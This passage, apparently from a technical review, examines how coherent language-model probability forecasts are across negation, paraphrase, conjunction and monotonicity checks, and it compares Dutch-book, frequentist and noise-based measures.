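Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. They picked 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each date, making 100 stock-days. All the dates fall after the release of GPT-OSS-120B, so that model could not have learned the returns in training. The prompts hid the stock's name and gave its past returns in units of their standard deviation. The boundaries between the four ranges were −1, 0 and 1 on this scale.

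GPT-OSS-120B answered the 14 one-day questions five times for each stock-day. The average guaranteed profit was 0.21 cents per dollar staked, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.27 cents. The profit was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 cent on six. Rounding could explain only 0.005 cents, because the model gave its probabilities to four decimal places.

These contradictions are small. In a negation pair with a profit of 0.21 cents, the sum of the two probabilities would differ from 1 by about 0.4 percentage points, far less than the ten or so points that Paleka and colleagues allow in the middle of the scale. But GPT-OSS-120B is not typical. The researchers chose it partly because it had seemed particularly coherent in early trials on other data, and it was the most coherent of the 15.

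The other models included versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 19.9 cents, almost a hundred times as much. On an average stock-day, at least one of its 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make them all coherent.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. One likely reason is that next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves even a good forecaster little room to score better than others. Several of the models also have training data from after the test period, so their accuracy scores may partly reflect memorized returns. Memorizing an outcome would not create incoherence,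 since the model could still give coherent probabilities of 0 and 1.

#### More logical relations between the questions

In a second set of tests, the prompt showed the past returns of two stocks. The model answered the 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about both together, such as whether both would fall sharply. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by 0.24 cents, more than the entire profit in the original test. Adding questions that linked the returns on two or more days also raised the average profit.

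Part of any such increase is built into the measure. A trader can always ignore new questions, so adding them can never lower the guaranteed profit. To separate this effect from that of the logical relations, the researchers compared sets of eight questions, four about the first stock alone and four about both stocks jointly. In a linked set, the joint questions combined one range for the first stock with each of the four ranges for the second, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that one range. In a dispersed set, each joint question used a different range for the first stock, so no such sum applied.

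Profits were higher on the linked sets, by about 0.10 cents for two stocks and by 0.21 cents in a similar test with two days. A coherent forecaster would score zero on both kinds of set, so the extra sum exposed contradictions already in the model's answers that had not affected the measure when the questions were less closely related.

Merely showing the second stock's returns in the prompt also made the answers about a single stock less coherent. Telling the model that it would forecast several days ahead changed its answers about the first day, so results for different numbers of days are hard to compare.

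#### Irrelevant remarks and repeated answers

The researchers also added one of seven short notes from the user to the prompt. In one the user mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70%. In others the user expressed fear or optimism about the stock, mentioned a love of gambling, or reported investing a tenth of their savings in the company. The seventh was the gut feeling of 70% described earlier. Most of the notes increased incoherence by a statistically significant amount, including the ones about coffee and the phone battery. The gut feeling and the optimistic note had the largest effects, and the biggest increase was about tenfold.

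Some of these notes might reasonably change a forecast, since a user who is optimistic about a stock may know something about it. But a forecaster that took that optimism as evidence should adjust its answers to all 14 questions consistently. The rise in incoherence means that the notes changed some answers without matching changes in others.

Random variation between runs explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, and averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book reduced the profit only modestly. A fixed σ can therefore mislead, because the frequentist metric allows for much more scatter than such repeatable answers have.

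Because the measure can be calculated without outcomes, the researchers could also ask about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.77 cents, three to four times the next-day profit, but they did not rise steadily with the time horizon. These questions were longer and worded differently, so the longer horizon may not be the only cause of the increase.

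All these results concern stock returns, and the tests of wording and context used only GPT-OSS-120B. The other models might rank differently under other prompts.

### What the choice of measure changes

The table compares the measures on the two negation pairs.

| Measure | 50% and 60% | 89% and 1% | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | Probability |
| Arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.057 | Dollars, with prices that move |
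| Frequentist metric | 0.14 | 0.30 | Gap relative to expected scatter |
| Linear program | 0.05 | 0.05 | Dollars per dollar of stake |

Arbitrage scores on different checks are all in dollars, so they can be added up into a trader's total profit, but a few extreme answers can dominate that total. A forecaster that gives 0.1% to both an event and its opposite scores about 5.5, more than 500 times the score for 50% and 60%. If it gives exactly 0% to both, the score is infinite. Under the linear program, the worst possible negation pair scores only ten times as much as 50% and 60%. An average arbitrage score is best read with the failure rate, which shows whether the contradictions are common or just a few very large ones.

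The number of questions also affects the measures differently. Suppose a forecaster assigns 40% and 60% to two wordings of the same question. The arbitrage metric is about 0.041, and the linear program gives 0.10. If a tester adds two more wordings and the forecaster again answers 40% and 60%, the arbitrage metric doubles to about 0.082 because the trader can profit from every market. The linear program still gives 0.10 because the trader must spread the same total stake over more questions.

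When questions fall into logically unconnected groups, the linear program measures only the worst group's violation. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) limits the stake on each question separately, which makes the measure a weighted average of the changes needed for coherence. If a set of ten questions contains one negation pair at 50% and 60% and eight unrelated questions, the linear program gives 0.05, the same as for the pair alone, while Kato's measure with equal weights gives 0.01. The linear program is better for finding a serious contradiction, and Kato's measure is better for describing overall coherence.

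A contradiction can also go undetected when only a few questions are checked together. If three candidates are competing for one seat and a forecaster gives each of them 40%, any two of the forecasts are compatible, since they add up to only 80%. All three add up to 120%, and a trader who sells a third of a ticket on each earns 6.7 cents per dollar of stake. Dragonevskiy builds a scale from this by limiting how many questions a trader may combine in one set of bets. The measured incoherence cannot fall as the limit rises. Checking small combinations is manageable, but checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large set of questions. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the sets of questions are similar in size and structure.

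None of these measures shows how badly calibrated a forecaster is. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives rain a 100% chance before every wet day and a 0% chance before every dry one. When asked whether tomorrow will be dry, it always answers 50%. Its answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, but the two add up to 150% or 50% every day, and the linear program finds a guaranteed profit of 25 cents per dollar. Kato uses a similar case to show that an average incoherence score doesn't measure how miscalibrated the individual answers are.

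## Negation: opposite outcomes must sum to one

An event either happens or it doesn't, so a forecaster's probabilities for the event and its opposite must add up to 1. The same rule applies to any partition, meaning a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. A question and its negation form the shortest possible partition. If four teams remain in a knockout tournament, one of them will win, so their probabilities of winning must add up to 1.

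Two more of the checks that Paleka and colleagues use, But and AndOr, also add probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to rain on Saturday and 20% to rain only on Sunday. These cases cannot both occur, and together they cover every way it could rain that weekend, so But requires the forecaster to give 50% to rain on at least one day. Now suppose it also gives 15% to rain on both days. Rain on Sunday then has a probability of 35% (20% plus 15%), and the probabilities for the two days add up to 65%. AndOr requires the forecasts for "at least one day" and "both days" to add up to the same total, which they do at 50% and 15%.

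The same fault can affect these checks very differently. If every forecast is five points too high, negation pairs add up to 110%, three-outcome partitions to 115%, and ten-outcome partitions to 150%. The But check is off by only five points, because it has two inflated forecasts on one side and one on the other. AndOr has two on each side, so the errors cancel and the forecaster passes. Long partitions are therefore good for detecting a general tendency to answer too high. A failure on AndOr means the errors differ from question to question.

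The forecaster that always answers 50% passes the AndOr check as well as Negation. However, its probabilities for three candidates competing for one seat add up to 150%. It also fails the But check, because it gives "P or Q" 50% while the two cases that make it up, "P" and "Q but not P", total 100%. Under the arbitrage metric, a trader would move the prices of those two cases to 33.3% each and the price of "P or Q" to 66.7%, for a guaranteed profit of 17 cents, above the pass mark of 1 cent.

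A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation test only because there are two outcomes. With three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, its answers would sum to more than one, but a forecaster that splits probability evenly among them would still pass. Li and colleagues point out that answering 1/3 for each of three outcomes and 2/3 for each opposite satisfies every condition they test but gives no information about the case.

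### Writing the opposite of a forecasting question

A true negation resolves yes in exactly the cases where the original resolves no. For example, Fluri and colleagues paired a question about whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 with one about whether half or less will be. If the second question said "fewer than half" instead, neither would resolve yes in an even split, which is possible because the Senate has 100 seats.

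The deadline also has to stay the same, as the Mars question showed. "Will people first land on Mars after 2030?" sounds like the opposite of a landing by the end of 2030 but leaves out the possibility that nobody ever lands. A forecaster that gives 10% to a landing by 2030, 60% to a first landing later and 30% to no landing at all is coherent, even though its answers to the two questions sum to only 70%.

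Rules for unclear cases are easier to get wrong. The question about Russian astronauts landing on the Moon resolves no if public information is ambiguous or lacking, unless an official body confirms success. Suppose the negation also resolves no when the facts are unclear. A forecaster that gives 3% to a confirmed success, 92% to a clear failure and 5% to a disputed outcome would then answer 3% and 92%, which fail under the arbitrage metric even though the forecaster has made no mistake. To be a true negation, the second question must resolve yes when the facts are unclear.

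If a question and its negation are void in the same circumstances, each forecast is a probability given that the question is not void, and the two still add up to 1. If the rules for voiding them differ, the sum can differ from 1. Suppose a football team has a 50% chance of winning a match and a 40% chance of playing it without winning, and the match has a 10% chance of being cancelled. If "Will they win?" resolves no on cancellation, the correct forecast is 50%. If "Will they fail to win?" is void on cancellation, the correct forecast is 40/90, or 44%, and the pair adds up to 94%.

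For a conditional question, the negation keeps the condition and reverses only the outcome. The negation of "Given a Russian Moon landing, will SpaceX land people on Mars?" is "Given a Russian Moon landing, will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars?" Reversing the condition produces a question about a different situation, so the two probabilities need not sum to one.

### Failure rates in the two founding studies

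The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 175 negation pairs. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo's two probabilities summed to a value more than 0.2 away from 1 on 52.6% of pairs, compared with 10.9% for GPT-4. The average distance from 1 was 0.34 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.10 for GPT-4. At temperature 0.5, the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 58.9% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 8.6% for GPT-4.

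Fluri and colleagues read the responses and traced many of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest gaps to misreading. Sometimes the model missed the word "not" or otherwise took the question to be about the opposite event. In other cases it understood the question and reasoned correctly, but gave the probability of the original event as its final answer. If a model gives the same probability p to an event and its negation, the gap is |2p − 1|. That is 0.8 when p is 90% but zero when p is 50%, so the check cannot catch the mistake in the second case.

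GPT-4 handled negation correctly on the same questions. Much of its improvement may therefore come from better reading, which makes it weaker evidence that the model's beliefs about the world are more consistent. The remaining gaps, which average about ten points, need another explanation.

The table gives the share of failed checks in the December 2024 study by Paleka and colleagues, under the arbitrage metric.

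| Forecaster | Questions | Negation | AndOr | But |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Forecasting websites | 58% | 65% | 60% |
| o1-mini | News | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | News | 43% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | Resolving by 2028 | 49% | 46% | 58% |

These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 10.9%, which looks far better, because the later study used a stricter threshold. In that study, a pair of forecasts near 50% fails if the gap is about ten points, instead of twenty. The questions were also longer and included full resolution criteria.

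On the news questions, the reasoning model o1-mini failed more Negation pairs than GPT-4o-mini and had a worse average score (0.08 against 0.036). A forecaster that gives 64% to both an event and its opposite scores about 0.08. o1-mini failed the But check less often than GPT-4o-mini, but its average score was about twice as high (0.11 against 0.053), so its contradictions were larger.

A uniform tendency to answer too high or too low cannot explain the failures in the AndOr column, because such errors cancel there. It also poorly explains the high failure rates on But, which is less sensitive to this bias than Negation is. The models' errors must have varied between the questions in a tuple. One possible reason is that "Q but not P" requires a model to handle a combination and a negation at once, although the failure rates alone cannot confirm this.

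These models all date from 2024, and current ones may be much more coherent. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills comparing language models with human judges, in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

### A model that answers only in probabilities

In the most detailed recent test of negation, Li and colleagues compared Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026, with the two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B described earlier. Jev is a typed-decision model, which reads a text and answers a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question about it with a probability instead of words. TypeSafe says Jev is trained for calibrated decisions but does not guarantee that the model's answers to separate questions will be consistent.

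The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the system had to classify the relation between two sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. In the other 60, it had to judge whether passages from a medical study supported a yes answer, a no answer or neither. Some items were hard even for people. For one pair of sentences about screening for substance abuse, 60 of 100 human annotators chose contradiction, 37 chose neutral and 3 chose entailment.

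The researchers asked whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two labels applied. They also asked one multiple-choice question per item. Every question repeated the definitions and stated that exactly one label applied, which rules out most of the faults that can make a negated forecasting question unreliable. The questions produced 480 negation pairs.

| System | Average gap | Gaps above 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
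|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Jev had the smallest average gap, but Qwen's written probabilities were less often off by more than 10 percentage points. About 70% of those written probabilities were either 5% or 95%. A pair with one of each adds up to exactly 100%, while a pair with the same number twice misses by 90 points. This helps explain why Qwen's written probabilities failed less often than Jev but by much more when they did.

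Confidence could make a comparison like this misleading, because a system that answers near 0% or 100% has little room for small errors and may look coherent for that reason alone. The researchers therefore picked out the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's next-word readout gave similar probabilities to the plain statement. On these pairs, Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, the same difference as in the full set.

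Double negation was another possible problem, since "the label is not contradiction" and "the label is not negative" are both close to double negatives. Leaving out these two labels widened the difference between the models. Jev's gap fell slightly to 0.057, while Qwen's rose to 0.385 because Qwen had been most coherent on the two labels left out.

Both controls used Qwen's next-word readout, so Jev's smaller lead over the written readout does not have the same support. Jev's own violations are still real, because random variation between repeated calls would produce an average gap of only about 0.013.

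The problem was larger with three outcomes. When Jev answered a separate yes-or-no question about each label, its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When it answered a single multiple-choice question, its probabilities always added up to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no answers by about nine percentage points per label. Dividing the yes-or-no answers by their total did not remove this difference, so the excess total does not fully explain it.

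The study tested texts rather than forecasts, and it covered only one language model and one wording of each negation. Jev's answers to "not X" and to "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060 on average. This difference is almost as large as Jev's negation gap, so part of that gap may reflect a general sensitivity to wording.

### Sums above one and sums below one

The average sum of a model's negation pairs shows whether its probabilities tend to add up to too much or too little, which a failure rate doesn't. The two errors suggest different causes. Jev's pairs added up to 1.054 on average, so its average answer was 52.7%. Exactly half of the questions in such pairs resolve yes, so a tester can detect this bias without knowing any outcomes.

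A sum above 1 might mean that a model tends to answer yes to any question, or that it overestimates whichever outcome the question names. A sum below 1 suggests a tendency to answer no. A large gap can also occur without these tendencies. When GPT-3.5-turbo gave an event and its opposite the same probability, the sum was too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones.

When the probabilities in a negation pair don't sum to one, the pair alone is not enough to tell which is off. This is easier when exactly one of three labels is correct, because coherent probabilities must average 1/3 over the labels and 2/3 over their opposites, whichever label is correct. Li and colleagues used these averages to measure the average error for each form of question, in percentage points.

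| System | "X" | "Not X" | "Y or Z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +4.7 | +0.7 | −4.3 |
| Qwen, next-word probability | −9.5 | −16.9 | −23.2 |
| Qwen, written probability | +0.9 | +4.6 | Not tested |

Only Qwen's next-word readout is biased in the same direction throughout, towards "no". The bias was strongest for statements about the opposite of a label, with or without the word "not". On average, it gave 11% to "the label is entailment" and 42% to "the label is not entailment", which add up to 53% instead of 100%. The sums were no closer to 100% when the probability of the plain statement was near 0% or 100%. The readout could give a label a probability near 0% and still give the statement that the label did not apply a probability well below 100%.

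For both Jev and Qwen's written readout, the probabilities of a statement and its negation summed to 1.054 on average. Most of the excess came from the plain statements for Jev and from the negated ones for Qwen. Jev's excess isn't just a general bias toward yes, because its probabilities for "Y or Z" were too low.

#### Support theory and a pull towards 50%

People are known to overestimate the probability of the outcome a question names. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people compare the evidence for that outcome with the evidence for all the alternatives. They overestimate the named outcome because they underrate the alternatives when these are grouped together.

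For example, suppose three candidates are equally strong, each with a support of 1. Someone who judges one candidate at a time and thinks of the other two as "the rest" might give those two a combined support of 1.5 instead of 2. Each candidate then gets a 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, chance of winning, and the three chances add up to 120%. The chance that a given candidate loses is 1.5/2.5, or 60%, so each negation pair still adds up to 100%. Naming the other two candidates should bring their combined support closer to 2 and raise the estimated chance of losing above 60%.

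Jev's answers partly fit support theory. Its probabilities for an outcome and its negation summed to much closer to 1 than its probabilities for three labels did. But its answer was five points lower when the question named the two alternatives instead of saying "not X", whereas the theory predicts a higher answer. Qwen's next-word readout also changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, and its three-label sums averaged 0.71, whereas people's sums tend to exceed 1.

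A pull towards 50% would explain more of Jev's errors. Suppose a forecaster moves every answer 28% of the way from the correct probability to 50%. An outcome at 33.3% becomes 38%, and one at 66.7% becomes 62%. Negation pairs still add up to 100%, but three outcomes at 33.3% now add up to 114%. Jev's answers to "X" and "Y or Z" were close to 38% and 62%. The negated statements fit less well, because the pull would also make them about five points too low. They were three points too low on the medical items and three points too high on the sentence pairs.

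The same method would work for forecasts with three exclusive outcomes, such as a home win, an away win or a draw in a football match. A tester could ask for the probability of each result, of its negation ("not a home win"), and of the other two results by name ("an away win or a draw"), then compare the average for single results with 1/3 and the other two averages with 2/3. The failure rates in the 2024 study and the average gaps from 2023 cannot separate these causes, because a sum of 110% and a sum of 90% count as the same size of error in both measures.

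## Rewording a question, and how much of the difference is noise

The paraphrase constraint requires a forecaster to give the same probability to two questions if they resolve the same way in every possible case, however differently they are worded.

The set by Fluri and colleagues that contained the faulty "casualties" version also contains a sound pair. One question is whether armed conflicts between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and the other is whether clashes involving weapons between them will cause a minimum of 100 fatalities prior to 2050. Almost every phrase changes, but the countries, the number and the deadline stay the same.

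Two questions can look equivalent when they are not. "Will more than half of US senators be women in 2035?" and "Will at least 51 US senators be women in 2035?" are equivalent while the Senate has 100 seats. If a new state joined the union, there would be 102 senators, and 51 would be exactly half. Fluri and colleagues introduce the check with a pair that combines "by 2035" with "before 2035". These mean the same only if "by 2035" excludes the year 2035.

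A slightly faulty paraphrase can still expose a large contradiction. Cases in which both questions resolve yes count toward both probabilities, so the probabilities can differ by no more than the chance that the questions resolve differently. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance to a new state joining by 2035, coherent answers to the Senate questions can be at most three points apart, so a gap of 20 points would still be a mistake.

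### The paraphrase tests of 2023 and 2024

For the 2023 test, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 questions. Fluri and colleagues scored each question by the gap between the highest and lowest of its four forecasts. At temperature 0, this gap exceeded 0.2 on 32 questions (30.8%) for GPT-3.5-turbo and 13 (12.5%) for GPT-4. The average gap was 0.21 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4.

Some of these gaps would have appeared without any rewording, because a model can give different answers to exactly the same question. To measure this repeat noise, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times, word for word, and scored the answers in the same way. The largest gap exceeded 0.2 on 6% of the questions. That is just under a fifth of the 30.8% for reworded questions, so they concluded that randomness accounts for less than 20% of the large gaps.

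Each forecast in both the test and the control was the median of several queries, so a user who asks only once would see more noise. The paper reports the control only for GPT-3.5-turbo, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's 12.5% is noise.

Rounding also creates small gaps. Both models often answered in multiples of 5%, so two nearly identical judgements could come out five points apart. Fluri and colleagues attribute the rounding to "50%" being more common than "51%" in the training text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Rounding cannot explain gaps above 0.2, but it can cause failures under a stricter pass mark. If a forecaster rounded 2.4% down to 0% for one wording and 2.6%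 up to 5% for another, the arbitrage metric would be 0.051, five times that pass mark.

Paleka and colleagues used that pass mark in 2024, with two wordings per question. OpenAI's o1-mini failed 56% of the paraphrase pairs from forecasting websites and 53% of those from the news, and GPT-4o-mini failed 27% of the news pairs. As with negation, these rates can't be compared directly with the 2023 ones because the pass mark is stricter. The 2024 rates also include an unknown amount of repeat noise.

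### How large a gap noise can produce

Suppose a forecaster's answers to an even-odds question and to its negation each vary around 50%, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of five points. The sum of the two answers then has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or 7.1 points, so it misses 100% by more than ten points (1.41 standard deviations) about 16% of the time. If the forecaster answers one question four times, the highest and lowest answers differ by 2.06 standard deviations on average, or about ten points.

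The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of scatter.

| Standard deviation of one answer | Negation pairs off by more than 10 points | Average spread of four answers | Sets of four that spread over more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Under 0.1% | 4 points | Almost none |
| 5 points | 16% | 10 points | 2% |
| 10 points | 48% | 21 points | 49% |

The last column rises steeply, so noise probably made up a larger share of a typical gap than the 2023 control suggests. The figure of less than 20% only describes how many gaps cross the 0.2 line. Under these assumptions, 6% of the sets would spread over more than 20 points if the standard deviation were 5.7 points, and 30.8% would if it were 8.2 points. Variances add, and 5.7² is about half of 8.2², so repeat noise would account for about half of the variance between wordings. The average gap of 0.21 suggests a larger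 standard deviation between wordings, about ten points, which would reduce the share of noise to about a third. Both estimates are rough, since real answers are not normally distributed.

Adjusted for the number of answers compared, GPT-4 was more consistent across rewordings than between questions and their negations, even though its average gap was 0.13 on paraphrases and 0.10 on negation. The paraphrase gap is the largest among four answers, which by the same arithmetic is on average 1.8 times as large as the gap in a negation pair with the same scatter.

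Even if wording had no effect, enough repeat noise could produce the 2024 failure rates. For forecasts near 50%, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 6.4 points per answer to produce GPT-4o-mini's 27%, and about 11 points to produce o1-mini's 53%. Even GPT-3.5-turbo's medians varied by nearly six points, so noise alone could plausibly explain much of GPT-4o-mini's rate. It is a less likely explanation for o1-mini's, although a model that writes new reasoning for every answer may well vary more from run to run.

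### Measuring the noise before testing the wording

To separate the effect of rewording from noise, a tester can first ask each wording several times in separate sessions, with the same model, prompt, temperature and readout. The spread of the answers to a single wording is the repeat noise. The tester then checks whether the average answers to the different wordings differ by more than this noise would produce.

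Suppose a forecaster answers each of two wordings ten times, with a standard deviation of five points, and the averages are 50% and 56%. Each average has a standard error of 5/√10, or 1.6 points, and the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points. The six-point difference is therefore 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large less than 1% of the time. With only one answer per wording, a six-point difference could easily be chance, because its standard deviation would be 7.1 points.

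Answers that cluster at multiples of five don't follow a normal distribution, so the tester can use a method that doesn't assume one. A program can shuffle the 20 answers between the two wordings thousands of times and count how often the averages end up at least six points apart. If this rarely happens, the wording matters.

Noise differs between forecasters, so a tester can't assume that one model's noise level applies to another. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts vary so little when the same prompt is repeated that almost any gap between wordings would be a real effect. Its incoherence rose up to tenfold when the prompt included a short remark from the user.

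A difference larger than the noise shows that the wording matters, but not how. One kind of wording might always push the answer in the same direction, for example if "fail to land" makes a landing seem less likely than "not land". Or each reworded question might shift the answer by an arbitrary amount that stays the same whenever it is asked. To tell these apart, the tester can reword many questions in the same way and average the signed differences. A consistent push will remain, while arbitrary shifts will mostly cancel. Averaging a forecast over several paraphrases also reduces arbitrary shifts, but repeating one wording does not.

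Fluri and colleagues argue that it is fair to count random answers as inconsistent when the stakes are high. This makes sense for someone who will ask once and act on the answer, since both noise and wording affect that answer. A developer trying to improve the forecaster needs to know how much of the inconsistency comes from each, because taking more samples reduces only the noise.

### Rewording in studies from 2026

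Several studies from 2026 test rewording in tasks close to forecasting. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) makes the comparison with repeat noise recommended above, using advice on high-stakes decisions. Across seven models, describing the same odds in terms of losses instead of gains changed the advice substantially more than repeating the same prompt did. The shift in the study's measure of risk was about five times as large when the chance of a good outcome was 20% as when it was 80%. Because the prompts gave the odds, this is evidence about how models use probabilities rather than how they estimate them.

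*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines how models change a probability when they receive new evidence. For Qwen3, presenting the evidence as fact rather than as a secondhand report made an average difference of 2.0 points. Asking for several estimates instead of one mattered more, making a difference of 7.9 points. The 2.0-point difference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a secondhand report is weaker evidence than an established fact.

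*KairosAgent* (2026) presents a system that forecasts series of numbers using written descriptions of their shape. Paraphrasing these descriptions changed its mean squared error by at most 0.002, for example from 0.583 to 0.585. This suggests that rewording did little harm to accuracy, but individual forecasts could still have changed, with some improving while others got worse.

The closest recent test of the paraphrase constraint is still the comparison of Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z". The answers differed by six points on average, several times what noise from repeating the same question would produce.

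### Noise that shifts the average

Noise can also cause errors that don't average out. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed a model of human judgement called probability theory plus noise. In this model, a person estimates a probability by drawing samples, such as memories of similar situations, and counting how many contain the event. The person misreads each sample with probability d, counting a yes as a no or a no as a yes. If the event's underlying probability is P, a sample counts as a yes either because it is one and the person reads it correctly, or because it isn't and the person misreads it. The expected answer is therefore:

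P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = (1 − 2d)P + d

When d, the chance of misreading a sample, is 10%, an event with a probability of 90% gets an average answer of 82%, and one with a probability of 10% gets 18%. The misreadings are random, but they move average answers towards 50% because a likely event has more yes samples to misread than no samples, and an unlikely event has more no samples.

This affects the consistency checks differently:

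- **Negation:** the expected sum is (1 − 2d)(P + 1 − P) + 2d = 1, so there is no bias.
- **AndOr:** each side contains two forecasts and therefore 2d, which cancels.
- **But:** the forecasts for "P" and "Q but not P" together contain 2d, while the forecast for "P or Q" contains only one d. The two parts exceed the whole by d on average.

In general, the expected error is d times the difference between the number of forecasts on each side of the equation. For example, the probabilities of "only P", "only Q" and "both" should add up to the probability of "P or Q". This equation has three forecasts on one side and one on the other, so the expected error is 2d.

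The formula moves each answer a fraction 2d of the way to 50%, so the 28% pull considered earlier for Jev corresponds to d = 0.14.

Averaging many answers to the same question would remove the scatter but not this shift. A tester who had allowed for repeat noise would still find a violation on the But check, even though random misreadings caused it. Paraphrases would agree on average as long as d stayed the same, but if a more complicated wording raised d from 5% to 15%, the average answer for an event at 90% would fall from 86% to 78%. Under this model, harder wordings should therefore give answers closer to 50%.

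#### Language models on the same identities

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which are now old. The questions covered 24 pairs of events in or by 2025. Half the pairs were about the weather on a randomly chosen day in England, such as rain and cold, and the other half were about events such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. The models gave only a number for each event and for combinations of the two.

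The models' results resembled those of people. Identities with equal numbers of forecasts on both sides, such as AndOr, nearly held on average. Those with one extra forecast on one side, such as But, deviated in the predicted direction, and those with two extra deviated more. Larger models had smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

This is weaker evidence for the noise model than it seems. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a forecaster that gives the same answer to every question would produce a similar pattern, but they rule this out because the models' answers varied. A tendency to answer a few points too high would also produce it, since each extra forecast would add the same excess. A negation check could separate this explanation from the noise model, because the probabilities of an event and its negation would add up to more than 1 if answers were generally too high, but not under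 the noise model. Zhu and Griffiths did not ask about the plain negation of an event.

The 2024 failure rates for But and AndOr can't settle the matter because they don't record the direction of each error, which is what the model predicts. Ku and colleagues, including Zhu and Griffiths, add that a failure may come from how a query is phrased rather than from a lack of underlying ability.

#### The Bayesian sampler

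Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, so variance plotted against the average forms an upside-down U. Sampling produces this shape, and the frequentist metric assumes it. Repeat noise therefore has to be measured near the probability being studied. Under simple sampling, a standard deviation of five points at 50% corresponds to about two points at 5%.

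They prefer a rival explanation called the Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed for human judgement in 2020. Here the judge reads all the samples correctly but doesn't trust a small number of them completely. Before counting, the judge adds β imaginary samples in which the event happens and β in which it does not. If the event occurs in x of N real samples, the answer is (x + β)/(N + 2β), and the expected answer is:

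(N/(N + 2β))P + β/(N + 2β)

Setting d = β/(N + 2β) turns this into the formula for the noise model, so the two explanations predict the same average on every check. With eight real samples and β = 1, for example, d is 10%, and an event at 90% again gets an average answer of 82%. But the pull towards 50% has a different cause in each model. In the Bayesian sampler, it is a sensible precaution when there is little evidence, and it weakens as the number of samples grows. In the noise model, more samples reduce the scatter but not the pull.

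Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' answers do not clearly favour either explanation. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be described, using another of de Finetti's theorems, as implicit Bayesian inference. This link to training is a conjecture, because the theorem requires that the order of the data doesn't matter, which they accept may not hold for the words in a prompt, and because they assume that the model's stated probability matches its underlying one.

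The two explanations do make different predictions about scatter. If m is the average answer, the variance over repeated answers is:

- **Noise model:** m(1 − m)/N
- **Bayesian sampler:** (m(1 − m) − d(1 − d))/N

The two models differ most clearly for almost impossible events. With eight samples and d at 10%, both predict an average answer of 10% for an impossible event. The Bayesian sampler gives exactly 10% every time, because none of the real samples contains the event. The noise model gives 0% in 43% of runs, when the judge misreads none of the eight samples, and 12.5% or more in the rest. Asking a language model many times about events close to 0% or 100% would therefore be a better test than asking about events near 50%, where both models predict a lot of scatter.

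## Monotonicity: later deadlines, lower thresholds and quantities that cannot reverse

A candidate who wins an election by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%, so a forecaster must give the 1% margin at least as high a probability as the 5% margin. The example comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), which argues that directly conflicting forecasts are a poor guide to decisions because it is unclear how to reconcile them.

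Under a monotonicity constraint, as the question changes in one direction, the answer may move in only one direction or stay the same. For example, extending a deadline cannot make an event less likely to have happened by then. The constraint also applies to forecasts of quantities that cannot reverse. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall and the world record for the 100 metres cannot get slower, so forecasts for successive years must not do so either.

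### Deadlines and thresholds

The rules for deadlines and thresholds both hold because one event implies the other. If people land on Mars by 2030, they have also landed by 2035, and if ten people land, at least one has. The table shows one coherent set of forecasts.

| People who have landed on Mars | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
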